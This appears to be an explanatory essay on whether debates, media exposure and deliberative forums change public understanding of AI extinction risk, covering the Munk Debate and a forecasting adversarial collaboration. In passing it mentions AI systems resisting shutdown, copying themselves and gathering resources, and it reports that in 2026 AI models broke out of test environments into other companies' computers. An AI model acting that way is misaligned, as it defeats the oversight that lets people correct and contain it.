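"Understanding" can mean several things, and a debate may improve one without affecting the others. A listener may change her opinion, for example by raising her estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%. She may learn about the dispute itself, such as that researchers' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty, which need not change her own estimate. Or she may become able to explain why the side she rejects holds its view, in words that side would accept.

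Most of the research measures opinions. In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people read about issues such as a plan to limit a city's growth. Some read that it would preserve open space, some that it would make housing more expensive, and some read both. Each argument moved opinion when people read it alone. When they read two strong opposing arguments, the effects largely cancelled out. A weak argument did little even when repeated, and it could backfire when it appeared beside a strong one.

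This is mildly good news for debates, since it suggests that people notice the quality of an argument and don't simply follow the one they have heard most. But when opinions end up where they started, the poll can't show whether people weighed both arguments or ignored them.

The timing of opposing messages also affects their influence. In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported that competing messages offset each other when people received them together, but that when days or weeks separated them, most people were swayed more by the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought hard about the first message tended to stick with it. On *Hard Fork*, Narayanan may therefore have had an advantage over Kokotajlo merely because he appeared a week later.

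Hearing from the other side can also harden opinions. In a study reported in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues recruited 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly and paid some of them to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became noticeably more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, though that change could have been due to chance.

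However, most posts from opposing politicians attack the other side or celebrate their own, so readers have little chance to learn why anyone believes them. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later gave people evidence against their views on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty, and found no such backlash. Bail's result suggests a risk more in mixing AI with party politics, which was already happening by September 2026, than in a calm conversation between two computer scientists.

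David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested longer exposure. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and in September 2020 paid about 300 of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead. Those who switched learned things that CNN had covered and Fox had mostly left out. They were five percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and six points more likely to think that many countries had controlled the virus better than the United States had. Some of their opinions also changed, with support for voting by post rising by seven points. They also became more likely to say that Fox would not report it if Donald Trump did something wrong.

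That last result comes close to showing a better understanding of the dispute, because viewers had learned what their usual source leaves out. A loyal listener to one AI podcast might similarly learn what it leaves out by listening to another for a month. But the effects of watching CNN had mostly faded two months later, after viewers had gone back to their usual programmes, and few of them would have watched it without being paid.

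There is less evidence on whether hearing opposing views helps people state the other side's reasons. In 2002 the political scientist Diana Mutz reported that Americans who talked about politics with people they disagreed with could list more reasons for opposing views. This doesn't prove that the conversations taught them the reasons, because curious people may seek out such conversations. Still, the finding suggests that it would be better to ask an audience after a debate for the other side's reasons than to ask who won.

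### Citizens with time to deliberate

Deliberative forums are designed to create conditions that television can't. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them a briefing that people on different sides have checked. The citizens discuss it in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again.

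In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and disliked each other less afterwards, while a comparison group that stayed home changed much less. The organisers can't say how much of this came from hearing opposing experts and how much from spending time with opponents informally. But the results show that disagreement doesn't have to harden opinions as it did on Twitter.

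In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford on a forum about AI for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants mostly accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. Meta, which sells AI, chose a subject that has little to do with extinction. In Britain, the organisation Connected by Data took a panel of eleven members of the public to events around that year's AI Safety Summit, and the panel recommended a global body to govern AI. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen citizens for their views on Europe's use of AI.

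These forums show that ordinary people can reach sensible recommendations about AI after a few days. But they mainly produced advice for companies and governments, which is little evidence of whether participants could have explained why Hinton and LeCun disagree. A forum to test this would be easy to design. Organisers could ask participants beforehand, and again a month later, to estimate the risk, guess what AI researchers think, and give the best argument against their own view.

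### The Munk Debate

The most famous debate on the subject took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

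The audience voted before and after the debate. At the start, 67% supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on a forum for people worried about AI. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records that support then fell by three percentage points, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the organisers' rules. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reports a fall of four points. Either way, nearly two thirds of the audience still supported the motion.

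In a notice about press coverage, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote doesn't show that, because three points is the net change. Among 1,000 people who voted both times, support would fall from 670 to 640 if 30 supporters switched sides and nobody else did. It would fall by the same amount if 360 supporters and all 330 opponents switched sides. The share of the audience that switched could therefore have been anything from 3% to 69%. If some people voted only once, it may be that nobody changed their mind.

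*Winning a Debate*, an analysis of votes at another debating series, Intelligence Squared, similarly criticises judging a debate by changes in percentage points. The method also favours whichever side starts with fewer supporters, because the other side has more people to lose. If the Toronto debate had taught nobody anything and 9% of the people on each side had switched at random, about 60 of the 670 supporters would have become opponents and about 30 of the 330 opponents would have become supporters. Support would have fallen by three points, and LeCun and Mitchell would have won.

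Even a perfect count of the people who switched sides would be weak evidence of how much the audience learned. Someone who arrived believing extinction was 60% likely and left believing it was 10% likely might vote for the motion both times, since a 10% chance is still a threat. Someone who learned for the first time why anyone expects a machine to resist being switched off, but found the argument unconvincing, would also have voted the same way twice. The motion didn't specify how likely a danger has to be to count as a threat, so some of the disagreement between voters may have been about what the word means.

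### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. A debate lasts about two hours and rewards the speakers for winning, and the institute wanted to know what would happen if both sides had much longer and tried to understand each other.

The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting news events. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held regular video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,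 and the typical worried participant spent 31.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how little their forecasts changed. The figures below are medians.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
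| Chance of AI better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Even the five-point fall among the worried participants had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the eleven lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously that spring. The project also defined catastrophe more narrowly than most. Its definition covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but excluded a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the control of machines.

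The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the two groups' disagreement did not arise because they misunderstood each other. After hearing each other's views, participants wrote down the best arguments for both sides, and each group's version of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. A reader who compared the lists noticed that the sceptics had omitted an important point, the worried group's first argument that survival requires many things to go right. Overall, participants had learned to state the other side's reasons but had kept their own opinions.

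The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by an expected 1.2 percentage points. Questions about AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, which people often argue about, were even less useful.

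The groups were much closer on the distant future. They gave almost the same chance of very capable AI by 2100, and similar chances of severe harm within a thousand years, including a collapse in population or extreme unhappiness. They disagreed mainly about whether the worst would happen this century. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human is extremely hard. The worried participants started from the fact that humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. They also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous. Many sceptics considered their own low forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

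Someone who hears only that one group says 20% and the other 0.12% would not guess most of this. A debate that revealed it would be worth hearing even if nobody's opinion changed. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly sorts arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals. A host could do a simpler version by asking each guest to summarise the other's position before replying to it, as the forecasters did on their calls.

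Readers of the institute's results disagreed about what the deadlock means for the risk. One commenter suggested that the worried group relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history can't cite history as evidence. Another agreed that this was probably why, but saw a long argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records as a strong sign that it isn't good enough. Both points are reasonable, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

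The superforecasters' record on AI is not especially reassuring either. In an earlier tournament the institute ran in 2022, the typical superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but they could still be wrong about extinction, because predicting AI's progress in mathematics is different from predicting what AI will do with that ability.

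That tournament had also ended in deadlock after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody will be embarrassed soon by a forecast about 2100. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. This is limited evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to arrive with superintelligence would make the same forecasts. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is stronger evidence. If specialists can misjudge the spread of opinion after months of discussion, a podcast listener is unlikely to judge it accurately after hearing two guests.

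The 22 participants had been chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most audiences. Each group still said it would be strongly influenced if its own peers changed their minds, and the sceptics said they would take demonstrations of dangerous behaviour seriously. In 2026 AI models broke out of their test environments and into other companies' computers, which is part of what the sceptics had asked to see. Asking the same 22 people the original question again would show whether events had persuaded anyone who was unmoved by eight weeks of argument.
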